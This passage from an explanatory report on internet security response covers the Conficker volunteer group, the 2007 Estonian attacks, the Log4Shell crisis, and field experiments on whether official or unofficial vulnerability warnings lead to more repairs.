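A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with version A or B. Volunteers who saw cleaning these computers as one of the group's goals called the result an "absolute failure" or said they had "barely even touched" the problem.

The volunteers needed the consent of about a hundred registries to block the domain names, but cleaning the machines would have required millions of owners to act, many of whom did not know they had the worm. Some ran pirated copies of Windows and avoided Microsoft's updates. Companies could make money by cleaning up for a particular internet provider, but nobody was paying for a cleanup of the whole internet. The volunteers got the addresses of infected machines from the sinkholes, but they contacted internet providers mainly through people they happened to know. According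 to Schmidt, some companies stopped their machines from reaching the sinkholes to keep outsiders from learning of the infection.

The group also started cleaning infected computers late, taking it up in earnest only after 1 April. In February, members had hoped to hold off the worm's author just long enough for people to install the patch. One member thought they should have started cleaning at once, while another thought nobody could have done it. The second view has some support, since Piscitello notes that earlier attempts to clean up after malicious software had also achieved little. A government could have offered money or changed the law. Joffe argued in a newspaper article that laws against running a program on someone else's computer also prevented scientists and governments from releasing a cure.

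Members were mostly critical of the US government. Its response team, US-CERT, joined their mailing list only in mid-March, nearly four months after the worm appeared. Members resented officials who read the list without contributing, and complained that agencies had copied their research into classified briefings without credit. The uncredited copying also created a technical risk, because an official who saw the same unverified finding in two places might take one as confirmation of the other.

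The Rendon Group's interviewees all came from companies, universities and non-profits, so this account lacks the government's side. An FBI agent had attended the Atlanta meeting, and some members did exchange information with officials they knew personally. Members also disagreed about what they wanted from the government. Some wanted money or closer cooperation, but several feared that putting the American government in charge would make it harder to work with other countries. China's early help suggests that this fear was reasonable.

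### Estonia, where officials were part of the network

Schmidt compared Conficker with an earlier case in which a government team did much of the coordinating. On the night of 26 April 2007, amid street riots, attackers began flooding Estonian websites with traffic. Some government sites received 100 to 1,000 times their normal load. The attacks on government bodies, banks and other organisations continued for more than three weeks.

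The defenders had been working together for years. In the late 1990s, security officers at Estonian banks began warning one another of attacks, breaking rules against sharing information between banks. They later brought in telephone and energy companies and lobbied for a national response team, CERT EE, which opened in January 2006. Many of the same people guarded the online voting in the parliamentary election of March 2007, seven weeks before the attacks. As in Australia, the volunteers were working together before the institution existed and helped to create it.

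Estonia's internet providers could filter out some of the hostile traffic, but it was better to stop it near its source, which required help from network operators abroad. The operators who could act fastest belonged to closed groups that admitted only people whom existing members trusted. These groups had not finished vetting Hillar Aarelaid, and his position as head of CERT EE was no substitute for their approval. By luck, an international conference of network operators opened in Tallinn on 7 May. There, someone Aarelaid had met at a security meeting in Seattle that January introduced him to two influential members of the groups.

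The Estonians could now send lists of attacking addresses directly to people who would block them. Until then they had relied on Finland's national team to pass the lists on. When attackers hit the Finns as well, CERT EE took over the Finns' software and distributed the lists itself. The defenders expected the worst attack on the night of 8 May, when Russia's Victory Day began in Moscow. It came on schedule, but they were ready, and handling it soon became routine.

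The police were responsible for finding the culprits but had little success. The defenders had identified some of the organisers by their online nicknames, but Russia refused a formal request for help. The Estonian police arrested one schoolboy, who had played a minor part.

### Why did the volunteers keep secrets?

Schmidt asked whether people could produce internet security the way they produce Linux or Wikipedia, a method scholars call peer production. Contributors of roughly equal standing choose their own tasks, without a manager or market price to direct them, and anyone may use and change the result. Schmidt found much of this in both responses. Most people took part by choice, and no single body could command the rest. Both responses, however, lacked openness to outsiders. Members shared a great deal with one another but little with the public, an arrangement he calls "gated openness".

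Schmidt thinks the defenders kept information secret mainly because the attackers were watching. In Estonia, attackers sent short bursts of traffic to measure how much the websites could handle, then measured again after the defenders added capacity. Four days after Microsoft announced the Conficker group, a variant of version B appeared that could receive updates without visiting a domain. Some members suspected that the worm's author had joined their mailing list. Schmidt also considers other explanations for the secrecy. Companies guard information that gives them an advantage over competitors, and the police want to control who sees evidence. When the Conficker group split into teams, only the core members could see everything, which strengthened their own position.

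This fear sometimes made the volunteers act rather like an authority. Core members considered asking the police to seize the computers of independent researchers who were about to publish details of the worm. When a founding member gave infection data to the Chinese registry without asking the others, they objected and later left him off the core mailing list.

Both responses also depended on ordinary hierarchies, because volunteers could list domains or hostile addresses, but employees of registries and internet providers had to act on the lists using their employers' equipment. Despite its official status, CERT EE had to persuade people much as the Conficker volunteers did, so the two cases differed less than that status suggests.

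The two reviews partly support Schmidt's explanation for the secrecy. The Rendon Group also describes members who feared that the worm's author was reading their messages, and Piscitello quotes researchers who called version C "a direct retort" to the blocking. But the volunteers left out some useful people by accident. One researcher who joined more than a month late told the Rendon Group that "nobody invited us". Some arguments about talking to the press were about who would get the credit. Openness sometimes helped too. The research institute SRI published its analysis of versions A and B on 4 February, before any of its staff had joined, and members used it widely.

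Piscitello attributes the group's failures more to its size than to its secrecy. He found that members learned things at different times, did not consistently encrypt sensitive messages and kept no complete record of what they had done. Personal trust had worked among a few dozen people but could not work among hundreds. The worm's author caused this problem too, because spreading the domain names over more than 100 registries forced the group to let in strangers as well as giving it a reason to be secretive.

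Schmidt's explanation fits the blocking better than the cleaning. Blocking needed a limited number of organisations, which the group could vet or at least identify. Cleaning meant sharing information with any company or internet provider that had the worm, and as several members observed, "you can't control who gets infected".

### What later botnet fighters inherited

Both reviews proposed supporting the volunteers with formal structures rather than replacing them with an institution. The Rendon Group recommended a formal leadership, better records and two or three paid staff to track daily tasks. Some members thought such staff might have prevented the mistakes in March, though others doubted it. Piscitello warned that relying entirely on volunteers would exclude people who could not take part for political, legal or personal reasons.

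ICANN turned some of its improvised arrangements into rules. A registry facing a security threat can now request an exemption from its contract through an expedited procedure. ICANN also added terms that require registries to take certain emergency measures on request. It never created the permanent response team it had planned for the domain name system.

Members of the security community founded OpSecTrust, a standing pool of vetted experts to call on in the next crisis. Several later groups divided themselves into specialised teams from the start, as the Conficker volunteers wished they had done. But Schmidt found that police units and large companies were more prominent in later botnet takedowns. The dispute over Microsoft's 2012 botnet seizure shows how this shift could strain older relationships.

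One Conficker veteran told Schmidt that it had been "a unique moment, because there weren't any rules", and did not expect another. Similarly, a security expert told Piscitello that people forgive someone once for breaking the rules in an emergency, but judge them more harshly the second time.

The Conficker group carried on, although some country registries soon tired of blocking domain names for version C. In 2012 the group was still producing a list of about 18.5 million names a year to keep machines that were still infected from receiving orders.

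## Which side was faster in the Log4Shell crisis?

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free software component that records what other programs are doing. It became public on 9 December 2021, and attackers could use it to run their own commands on a very large number of machines. The Conficker volunteers had spent months blocking one opponent, but any attacker could use Log4Shell, and the only lasting remedy was to replace the faulty code everywhere. Informal contacts spread the first warnings up to a day before government agencies did, though only the agencies could order some organisations to act. Volunteers also wrote the corrected version of Log4j. Installing it took much longer than writing it, and neither volunteers nor agencies could do it for the affected organisations.

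The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board, which the US government has since disbanded, was a panel of officials and company experts. It consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals over 90 days. The board was not independent of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks and advises companies. CISA was among the bodies the board assessed, but it also commissioned and supported the review and had an executive on the panel.

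### What Log4j does

Most programs keep a log, a record that operators consult when something goes wrong. A website might log each attempt to sign in, with the time and the name the visitor typed. Java programmers rarely write their own logging code because Log4j does the job well and is free. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that supports hundreds of open-source projects. In *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability* (2022), the foundation's president, David Nalley, told a Senate committee that products as varied as storage software and the game Minecraft used Log4j. GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* reports that one of the maintainers, Christian Grobmeier, learned that Minecraft used it when he went to help his son with the game, saw a warning about Log4j on the screen, and told him, "I'm sorry, it's my fault."

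In July 2013, a member of the open-source community proposed the feature that led to the flaw and supplied the code for it. Log4j let administrators put placeholders in the format of a log line, and it replaced them with real values such as the name of the user running the program. The new feature let a placeholder fetch its value through JNDI, a Java system for finding data and program objects, including those on other machines.

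Piotr Karwasz explains in *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?* that Log4j carried out the steps in the wrong order. It put the message into the log line before replacing the placeholders, so it also acted on any placeholder in the message. Somebody who typed a suitable placeholder into a sign-in box could make the machine fetch a program from a server they controlled and run it. They needed no password, and nobody at the other end had to click on anything. Analysts at the US national vulnerability database rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

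Programmers had downloaded Log4j 28.6 million times in the three months to November 2021, and almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on it. Companies built those projects into their own products, often without knowing that Log4j was inside. Apache, like most open-source organisations, had no list of its users, so it could not contact them.

### Five weeks of fixes and alerts

The dates below come from the board's review, apart from the name of the engineer, which Karwasz supplies.

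| Date (2021) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports the flaw privately to Apache |
| 29–30 November | Apache's developers start reviewing possible fixes on a public website |
| 1 December | Earliest known use of the flaw begins, apparently by someone testing Chen's example attack |
| 5 December | The developers add the fix to Log4j's source code |
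| 6 December | They mark a trial version for release |
| 9 December | BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posts a partly obscured example attack on WeChat, and reports of real attacks appear on Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache's first fixed version, 2.15.0, is available to everyone, and CISA issues its first alert |
| 13 December | CISA opens a guidance website and a public list of affected products |
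| 14 December | Apache announces a second serious flaw, which version 2.16.0 fixes |
| 17 December | CISA issues an emergency directive giving civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with Log4j |
| 18 December | Apache announces a third flaw, which version 2.17.0 fixes |
| 22 December | Security agencies from five countries publish joint advice |
| 28 December | Apache announces a fourth flaw, which version 2.17.1 fixes |

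Karwasz dates the first fixed version to 9 December, so his count of the days from report to release is 15 rather than 16.

If "faster" means the time from Chen's email to a safe internet, the answer is that nobody has finished. The stages have separate answers.

| Stage | How long it took | Who led | Which side was faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | More than eight years | A company researcher | Neither |
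| Fixing | 15 days to the first version, 34 to the last | Apache's volunteers | Volunteers, but no agency was writing a rival fix |
| Warning | Hours on social media, up to a day for agencies | Researchers and companies | Informal networks |
| Installing | 30 days before half of users had downloaded a fixed version | Each organisation's own staff | Officials could set deadlines, but only for some |
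| Cleaning up | Unfinished in 2026 | Each organisation's own staff | Neither |

### Why did nobody catch it earlier?

The board concluded that someone who understood the security risks of JNDI could have found the flaw in 2013 with a focused review, but that the volunteers did not have the resources for one. Apache's developers told the board that automated tests would have missed the flaw, though an extensive audit of the code might have found it. The board therefore recommended money, training and expert audits for volunteer projects. It also noted that finding the flaw in a published version would have set off the same scramble earlier.

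In *CSRB's Opus One*, the Danish programmer Poul-Henning Kamp thought the board had neglected the design decision itself. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in encryption software, was a programming mistake, but people had added the Log4j feature on purpose, and in Kamp's view it worked exactly as they intended. The board's appendix lists research from 2015 to 2019 that raised concerns about JNDI, but does not discuss why nobody reconsidered the feature.

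Kamp doesn't blame the volunteers for accepting it, because no established design principle he knew of ruled it out. He also argues that people who write free software cannot foresee who will use it. In 1994 he wrote a stopgap program for scrambling passwords, and two years later it protected half the passwords on a much larger internet. He recommends that projects write down the assumptions behind their design decisions where users will find them, and check from time to time that they still hold. Log4j's documentation, for instance, should have warned users about logging text from people who might be hostile.

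The project's history supports Kamp's main point. Karwasz notes that in November 2014, two months before the earliest talk on the board's list, somebody reported the order in which Log4j processed placeholders. The team classified the dangerous behaviour as a feature, kept it, and added an option to turn it off. Another reviewer would have helped only if they recognised the danger, so the board's emphasis on security expertise is more convincing than a general call for more review. In a 2025 exchange on an Apache mailing list, *Log4Shell was exploitable via a commit introduced from merging a user-provided*, one participant strongly disagreed that code review would have prevented the flaw, and attributed it to "systemic problems in software".

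However, Kamp's claim that everything worked as intended may go a little too far. Log4j's developers certainly meant it to perform lookups through JNDI, but it is less clear that they meant to let strangers trigger them.

### Fifteen days to the first fix

Apache's team discussed Chen's report within ten hours and concluded that the flaw was serious. The next day was Thanksgiving. Karwasz, who joined the project in January 2022 and later became its chair, counts 11 days from the report until the developers had written, reviewed and merged a fix, and suggests the holiday may account for four of them. Preparing a trial version took about two more days. Apache's rules then called for a 72-hour vote before release.

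The flaw became public on 9 December, during the vote, and the trial version turned out to have a problem. The team prepared a second one and approved it in seven hours with seven votes. Apache is a hybrid body that combines volunteers with standing rules. The foundation provided a security team, the authority to assign official vulnerability numbers and a release procedure. The volunteers did the programming and shortened the procedure when they had to.

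The Log4j maintainers had poor tools for releasing software. Karwasz's *Lessons from Log4Shell* describes an old release process that only a handful of people understood and ran on their own computers. A full build of the software and its website took hours, and a failure near the end meant starting over. By September 2024 the project had cut building and publishing to about 30 minutes.

The more serious delay was the time the fix spent in public before most users could install it. Apache had decided that an embargo was impractical for software with so many users, and its developers worked on a public website as usual. For nine days, anyone who read their changes closely could have worked out the flaw. BoundaryX's post analysed the trial version, so the board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected to it, had found the flaw by reading those changes. BoundaryX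 did not answer the board's questions, and the board couldn't confirm this.

Little harm seems to have occurred during those nine days until the last one. The board examined classified and unclassified information and found no confirmed attack before 9 December, apart from activity that looked like a test of Chen's example. But someone who used the flaw carefully on a few targets might have left no evidence, since many organisations did not record attempts to exploit Log4j even afterwards.

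Nalley told the Senate that Apache had released "the full solution" in about two weeks. This is generous, because the publicity drew researchers to Log4j and they soon found more flaws. Users who wanted full protection had to wait for version 2.17.1, 34 days after Chen's report, and Karwasz thinks they probably downloaded new versions three times. A slower first release might have included some of the later fixes, but attackers were already using the flaw on 9 December, and waiting would have left everyone without an official fixed version for longer.

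Karwasz has also worked out how the team would handle a repeat. It would write the fix in private, prepare a fallback that removes the dangerous feature, and use a 24-hour vote. With these changes, he expects the release to come seven days after the report instead of 15, and the fix to be publicly exposed for one day instead of nine. He still expects half of users to take 30 days to download the fix.

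### How the news travelled

Many of the people the board interviewed first heard of the flaw on social media, especially Twitter. The software company Splunk published instructions for detecting attacks on 9 December. CISA and Germany's federal security office issued warnings on 10 December, and the NSA's head of cybersecurity posted one on Twitter the same day. Officials responded far faster than they had to Conficker.

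Even a few hours' delay could matter, because one technology company saw a surge in scanning for the flaw less than two hours after it became public. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

After the first alert, most defenders still needed to know which of their products contained Log4j. CISA's public list, which opened four days after disclosure, helped them find out. The researcher Kevin Beaumont and staff of the Dutch national cyber security centre contributed what CISA described as critical input to the list, and many other researchers then submitted products. CISA also set up channels on the messaging service Slack, where companies and officials exchanged information as it came in. Companies in a partnership that CISA had recently founded gave it 17 threat analyses days before publishing them. The board's ties to CISA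 are a reason to discount its praise for this work somewhat, but several people from outside the agency also told the board that the partnership and the guidance had been useful.

The volume of help also caused problems. Defenders received alerts from Apache, vendors, researchers, journalists and several governments, and each new version of Log4j made some earlier advice outdated. Well-meaning researchers also scanned the internet for vulnerable machines, and many organisations could not tell them from attackers. The internet company Akamai estimated that about 57% of the attempts it saw in the first week came from known malicious sources. Another firm attributed much of the early activity it saw to security companies and researchers.

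### Five days inside a Swedish public body

Most accounts of Log4Shell describe the crisis from outside the affected organisations. *Log4Shell from the inside* (Andreasson, 2026) presents a case study that Andreasson and three colleagues published in 2025. They interviewed ten staff members at a large Swedish public body that delivers essential services, and examined its emails, status reports and timelines. The organisation had its own CERT, a separate IT service department and several subsidiaries.

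The CERT first heard of a possible vulnerability on Thursday 9 December, when a personal contact at another organisation told its technical lead. On Friday, other trusted outsiders told the CERT that the flaw might be rated critical, and its analysts felt compelled to warn staff and tell them how to protect their systems. On Saturday, a service provider telephoned the head of information security and the IT director to say that attackers had already exploited the flaw, and the CERT activated its emergency procedure.

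Getting everyone in the organisation to work from the same information took longer. The task force first met at 10 am on Sunday, when the service department also began listing its vulnerable servers. On Monday the CERT began meeting four times a day, producing a status report each time, while the task force continued to meet separately. Andreasson found that the organisation never had a single shared picture of the situation.

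Some of what the staff heard was wrong. On Monday the CERT had to withdraw Friday's instructions because more versions of Log4j had turned out to be vulnerable. On Tuesday its manager learned that the report of an attack had been a misunderstanding. The provider had found the flaw in its system, but nobody had exploited it. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Cyber situation awareness during an emerging cyberthreat* adds that inaccurate or late information sometimes led staff to do things that, in hindsight, they could have done differently.

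An informal contact gave the quickest warning in this case, but whether a source was formal did not reliably predict its speed or accuracy. The false report of an attack came from a supplier, and the advice that had to be withdrawn came from the organisation's own specialists, who had acted early on incomplete information. The study covers one organisation, and the researchers found six of the ten interviewees through other participants, so it can't establish how common this pattern was. Organisations without their own CERT probably had more difficulty responding, and few small companies have a technical lead whose friends would warn them about a new vulnerability.

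### Finding and replacing every copy

The board found that the organisations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j. They kept accurate inventories of their machines and software, had people who could judge which systems were most at risk, and could quickly bring together security staff, IT operations and outside suppliers. Standard security guidance recommends all of this, but few organisations could do it quickly enough to respond to Log4Shell.

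Others had to search with scanners and their own scripts, but Log4j was often buried inside another component, where common scanning methods could miss it. If it was inside a commercial product, they had to wait for the vendor. Meanwhile, they used stopgaps such as deleting the faulty part of Log4j, blocking suspicious traffic or disconnecting machines. In theory, a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, would have made the search easier. The board spoke to groups representing organisations that used these lists, but none reported finding Log4j with one.

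One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell, the equivalent of about sixteen people working full-time for a year. Organisations put off important work, including repairs to other vulnerabilities. The board also reported burnout among defenders, many of whom worked through weekends and the December holidays. It feared that some would leave the profession but did not measure how many did.

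Formal authority had its clearest advantage at this stage. CISA could order civilian federal agencies to act within two weeks, and the board heard that regulators could also put pressure on companies. No volunteer network could have done either. But organisations still had to find hidden copies of Log4j, and in July 2022, seven months after the flaw became public, the board found that many had not replaced all of theirs. Israel's national cyber directorate told the board that it had closed the flaw relatively quickly by assigning dedicated staff and resources to critical infrastructure organisations. This is the directorate's own assessment, but it suggests that an agency can speed up installation more by supplying people than by sending another alert.

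Download figures give a rough idea of the pace elsewhere. Karwasz reports that half of users had downloaded a fixed version within 30 days. In January 2022, ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable* reported that only 40% were adopting the two most recent versions after the holidays.

### Still in circulation

The FBI asked hacked organisations to come forward, but warned that there might be too many for it to respond to each one, according to The Washington Times (2022).

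The damage seems to have been smaller than experts feared. By July 2022 the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, although one security company had investigated several ransomware incidents that used it. There is too little evidence to credit the fast response, because most victims had no duty to report, nobody kept a central record of break-ins, and many organisations collected no data on the subject. The board was more confident that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or longer, and it called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability".

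Later figures from Sonatype are consistent with that forecast. The company runs Maven Central, the main public store of Java components, and sells tools for managing them. Its *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* counted more than 42 million downloads of vulnerable Log4j versions in 2025, or 13% of all Log4j downloads. The share had fallen below 10% in some markets but was between 20% and 45% in others. Sonatype's earlier *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* put the share between 8% and 29% in the ten countries with the most software developers.

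The 13% figure is a share of downloads, not of installed copies. Automated build systems download the same files repeatedly, and the three largest cloud providers account for 86% of all downloads from Maven Central. One forgotten build system could add thousands to the total. Still, each of these downloads puts a version with a well-known flaw into someone's software, four years after a safe version became available. Sonatype blames habit more than ignorance. Programmers choose a version once and copy it from project to project, or they inherit Log4j through another component that no team feels responsible for updating.

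Attackers also still target Log4j. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, ranked it third among the most frequently attacked flaws of 2025. Only React2Shell, which became public that December, and a 2017 flaw in the testing tool PHPUnit ranked higher. The ranking does not measure how many attacks succeeded. According to Talos, Log4j remains partly in old systems that nobody notices and partly in systems so important that their owners fear a patch would break them.

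## Does a warning work better when an official body sends it?

The slowest stage of the Log4Shell response was getting organisations to install a fix that already existed. A warning can speed this up only if it reaches somebody who can act and takes it seriously. One might expect a government security team to do better on both counts than an unknown researcher.

Researchers have tested this expectation in field experiments since 2014. They warn a random selection of the people responsible for flawed or hacked machines, leave others unwarned for a while, and compare how many in each group fix them. Warnings usually helped, though often not by much. Official channels were not clearly more effective than direct emails, and some official teams apparently never passed the warnings on.

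### How much one email achieves

An early trial concerned Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from web servers' memory. Three weeks after it became public in April 2014, more than half a million machines were still vulnerable. A team that included researchers at the University of Michigan excluded devices whose owners probably could not patch them, and found 4,648 contact addresses for the operators of the rest. They emailed a random half of these contacts on 28 April and the other half on 7 May. Each email listed the operator's vulnerable machines and linked to a repair guide.

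Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016) report in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* that, just before the second batch of emails went out, 39.5% of the warned operators had started patching, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting for a warning.

Suppose there were 1,000 operators in each group. In those eight days, 268 would have started patching without an email and 395 with one. The email therefore prompted 127 more operators to start, or about one in eight of those who received it, while 605 still had not. The result is sometimes given as a 47% increase, which is correct but doesn't show that most operators who received the email had not started. The team counted an operator as having started once it had patched one machine on its list, so fewer had presumably finished.

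The second half caught up after receiving its own emails, and within a couple of weeks about 57% of each half had started patching. By then every operator had been warned, so we can't tell from the trial how many would never have patched without an email and how many just patched sooner.

More than three quarters of the contacts never replied, but 59% of those operators had patched something within three weeks. Judging the emails by the replies would have greatly underestimated their effect.

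All the emails came from the same researchers, who had no official standing. The trial therefore gives a baseline for unofficial warnings, and later experiments compared other routes with that baseline.

### Sending the warning through national teams

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) made the most direct comparison in *You've Got Vulnerability*. They warned about industrial control systems, misconfigured firewalls, and machines that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. They sent some warnings straight to the contacts that network owners publish for complaints, and others to national CERTs, including US-CERT, to pass on. The direct warnings led to faster repairs, according to *Tell Them They Are a Responsible Entity, Not a Customer* (Ethembabaoglu, Kadenko and colleagues, 2026).

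*Hey, You Have a Problem* reports a larger comparison that a second team, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, ran in January and February 2016. The team had a list of 44,790 vulnerable websites. Nearly all of them ran outdated copies of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, and their owners could fix the flaw by updating. The other 925 were among the most visited sites on the web and had flaws of their own. Their owners apparently did not know about these flaws and had to work out how to repair them.

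The researchers randomly divided the sites into five equal groups. They sent one group no warning and warned the others by different routes, with reminders after two and four weeks. One group's warnings went to trusted intermediaries, namely the national CERTs of 20 countries, FIRST, and OpSecTrust, the closed community of vetted experts founded after Conficker. The table gives the share of sites that were no longer exploitable after about a month.

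| Who received the warning | WordPress sites | Sites with their own flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23.3% | 2.2% |
| Standard addresses, such as the site's webmaster | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| The registered owner of the web address | 26.5% | 11.4% |
| The company hosting the site | 25.8% | 8.6% |
| CERTs, FIRST and OpSecTrust | 25.9% | 16.8% |

Every route worked better than sending no warning, but no route was significantly better than all the others. For WordPress sites, the intermediaries added 2.6 percentage points. They appear to do best in the right-hand column, but each group there had only 185 sites, so their lead over the standard addresses was six sites.

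Even this lead may be due more to the volunteers than to the official teams. Each warning gave access to a technical report, and the researchers recorded whether anyone opened it. In the intermediaries' group, people opened reports on 70 of the 185 sites, nearly twice as many as by any other route. OpSecTrust accounted for 36 of the 70, and without it the total would have been 34, slightly below the 37 for the standard addresses. Stock and colleagues concluded that a researcher without access to that community could not have matched their result.

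The official teams were easy to reach. Eighteen of the 20 national CERTs reacted to the email, whereas every message bounced for half of the WordPress sites in the standard-address group. But ten of those 18 CERTs never opened any of the reports. Stock and colleagues thought it more likely that these teams had not forwarded the warnings than that they had forwarded them unread, since a careful team would look at a stranger's claims before vouching for them. The German CERT seemed more willing to forward the warnings, probably because it had dealt with the researchers' university before.

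Intermediaries took time to check and forward the warnings. One CERT sent out its warnings on Mondays, while the researchers had sent theirs on a Thursday. The delay did little visible harm. In the first week, the intermediaries' group still fixed the largest share of its WordPress sites, 7.8% against 5.1% in the group that received no warning.

Hosting companies were less reliable intermediaries. The five with the most sites in their group hosted 2,082 of them and opened no reports. Others overreacted by threatening to take down customers' sites unless the customers fixed the flaw quickly, and one threatened to sue the university.

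The main problem, whatever the route, was that so few warnings were read. People opened 2,064 of the 35,832 reports, or 5.8%. The flaw was fixed on about 40% of the sites whose owners read the report. At the end of the month, 74.5% of all sites were still exploitable.

*Make notifications great again* (2017), a study of misconfigured nameservers, also found that contact details were hard to collect in bulk, but that the people it reached were more likely to make repairs. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still treats finding reliable contacts and making sure that messages arrive as the challenge for researchers. An official intermediary makes the search for contacts easier, because researchers can write to one well-known address instead of thousands of doubtful ones, but the warning then also depends on the intermediary passing it on.

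### The same warning from three senders

In the trials so far, changing a warning's route also changed who read it first. Çetin and colleagues kept the recipients the same and changed the sender. From December 2014 to February 2015, they tracked 486 websites that a botnet called Asprox had hacked. They sent no warnings about roughly half of them. For the rest, they emailed the hosting company and the site's owner as one of three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail account, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware, an established non-profit that fights malicious software. The emails were identical apart from the sender's address and a link to cleaning advice.

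The botnet changed its methods partway through, so the researchers analysed two campaigns separately. In the second and larger one, companies or owners had cleaned 49% of the sites within 16 days of a warning from the individual, 44% after one from the university and 48% after one from StopBadware. Without a warning, they had cleaned 26%. Warnings therefore increased cleanup substantially, almost regardless of who sent them.

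In the first campaign, StopBadware did better (81%) than the individual (70%) or the university (65%), but each group had only about 20 sites and the differences were not statistically significant. The trial does not rule out a modest effect of reputation, particularly when the infection is easy to confirm, as it was in that campaign.

The recipient of the warning seems to have mattered more than the sender. The hosting company InMotion cleaned all 14 of its infected sites in the sample, while OVH, a much larger French host, cleaned about a fifth of its 38. The warning's content also mattered. In an earlier experiment by Vasek and Moore, which Çetin and colleagues describe, 62% of hacked sites were clean after 16 days if the warning gave details of the infection, compared with 45% without a warning, and warnings that lacked those details did no better than no warning.

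### What emails from strangers cannot test

StopBadware is well regarded but is not an official body, so even this trial did not compare a government's warning with a private one. Li and Stock used CERTs to pass on other people's findings. A CERT might well put more effort into an alert about a flaw it had investigated itself, and recipients might pay more attention to such an alert.

The trials also took place in conditions unlike the first days of Log4Shell. The Heartbleed emails went out after three weeks of publicity, while the WordPress flaws had received hardly any. Most of the recipients could have installed an existing patch at any time. The trials don't show whether people in an acute crisis might be more willing to act on a warning, or might receive so many that they miss the useful one.

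These trials provide even less evidence about warnings between people who already know each other. Çetin and colleagues point out that many reports of hacked machines pass between personal contacts, and that some hosting companies trust certain reporters enough to take sites down automatically when they report them. The researchers deliberately wrote to published addresses instead. They found that an unfamiliar sender gains little from a respectable name, but a familiar sender could still gain a great deal. Such trials miss cases like that of the Swedish public body that first heard of Log4Shell from a colleague elsewhere.

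One campaign that used established relationships had a much larger effect. Kührer and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of machines whose clock-synchronisation service attackers could use to amplify traffic. They gave lists of vulnerable machines to CERTs, clearinghouses and equipment makers, and worked with CERTs on public advice. Among 1.6 million machines, the number that attackers could still use fell by 92% in about three months. The researchers credited the reputable bodies that had passed on the warnings. But they had no unwarned group for comparison, so we don't know how many machines would have disappeared from the list anyway. In Stock's trial, nearly a quarter of the unwarned WordPress sites became safe within a month, mostly through routine updates.

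The emails in Çetin's trial also carried no threat. A regulator or company that can punish inaction may get more attention. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied one such measure, quarantining a vulnerable machine until its owner repairs it, because ordinary warnings had led to so few repairs. Whoever controls a machine's connection can quarantine it, and that is often a private internet provider.

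### Do specialist official teams do better?

National CERTs have little direct contact with the organisations they warn, which is one reason governments have encouraged separate CSIRTs for sectors such as health care and water. Supporters of sector CSIRTs argue that these teams know their sector's software and people, and have relationships that a researcher with a mailing list lacks.

Ethembabaoglu and colleagues examined this claim in the Netherlands, mainly through the CSIRT that serves about 350 municipalities. They interviewed 18 people in and around it, including security staff at nine municipalities, and later talked to other sector teams. The interviews support part of the argument. One municipal officer said of colleagues, "sometimes they don't take our word for it", and found the CSIRT's authority very useful in those cases. Some municipalities also turned the CSIRT's general advisories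 into tasks for their own staff. Others, especially large ones, complained that they got the same information sooner elsewhere.

Sector teams also protect their members from bad reports. An employee of the Dutch health-care team said that, after checking the flaws outsiders reported, it took no further action on 90% of them. Unchecked reports can do harm. In another experiment that Çetin and colleagues describe, researchers sent hosting companies false complaints about customers, and three of 22 companies suspended an account without any evidence. The vetting that slowed the CERTs in Stock's trial can therefore be worth the delay.

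The municipal team also passes on warnings that a particular machine is vulnerable. Its staff regarded this as a core service, but the municipalities hardly mentioned it. Some thought they had probably signed up and, having heard nothing, assumed all was well.

The Shadowserver Foundation scans the internet every day and sends its findings to national teams. The Dutch national team was supposed to forward relevant findings to the municipal team, which would alert the municipality. Ethembabaoglu and colleagues compared Shadowserver's reports for 2018 to 2024 with the municipal team's log of outgoing warnings. Municipal machines appeared in 67 types of report, but the municipal team had received warnings from only six of them, and it received none in 2019. Even for those six types, municipal machines appeared in the data on 1,365 days, but the team logged warnings on only 378.

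The national team had held back many report types to avoid overwhelming a small team. The person running the service at the municipal team did not know this. Nobody could fully explain the other gaps. The national team's staff suggested failed emails, software faults and perhaps an unticked box. One of the six report types had been switched on only in 2023, but leaving it out of the earlier years did not close the gap.

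Some of the researchers' matches may be wrong because they relied on two snapshots of the municipalities' internet addresses, from 2022 and 2024, although they removed matches where an address might have changed. The failure may also be less common in other sectors. At a workshop with seven people from Dutch sector teams, only one shared the worry about missing warnings, and two said their teams got Shadowserver's data directly. The others had no reliable way to know whether they were missing warnings.

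Trust between the municipal team and its members could not make up for warnings that the national team did not send. The missing warnings also weakened the relationship, because municipalities that received none had little reason to keep their details current. More than 100 of them had last updated their list of internet addresses in 2014, so a warning about a newer machine might not have reached its owner even if the national team had sent it.

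The Dutch authorities overhauled the system in late 2024. Ethembabaoglu and colleagues recommend that each team in the chain be able to check that warnings arrive and that someone acts on them. CISA also had difficulty checking the results when it warned organisations about flaws that ransomware gangs exploit. Its staff had to scan the internet again to find out whether anyone had fixed the flaws.

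## Who is told about a flaw first, and who decides?

The experiments with warnings all dealt with flaws that were already public. Before a flaw becomes public, a few people know about it and choose whom else to tell. The people they tell can protect themselves, while everyone else stays exposed without knowing it and has no say in the decision.

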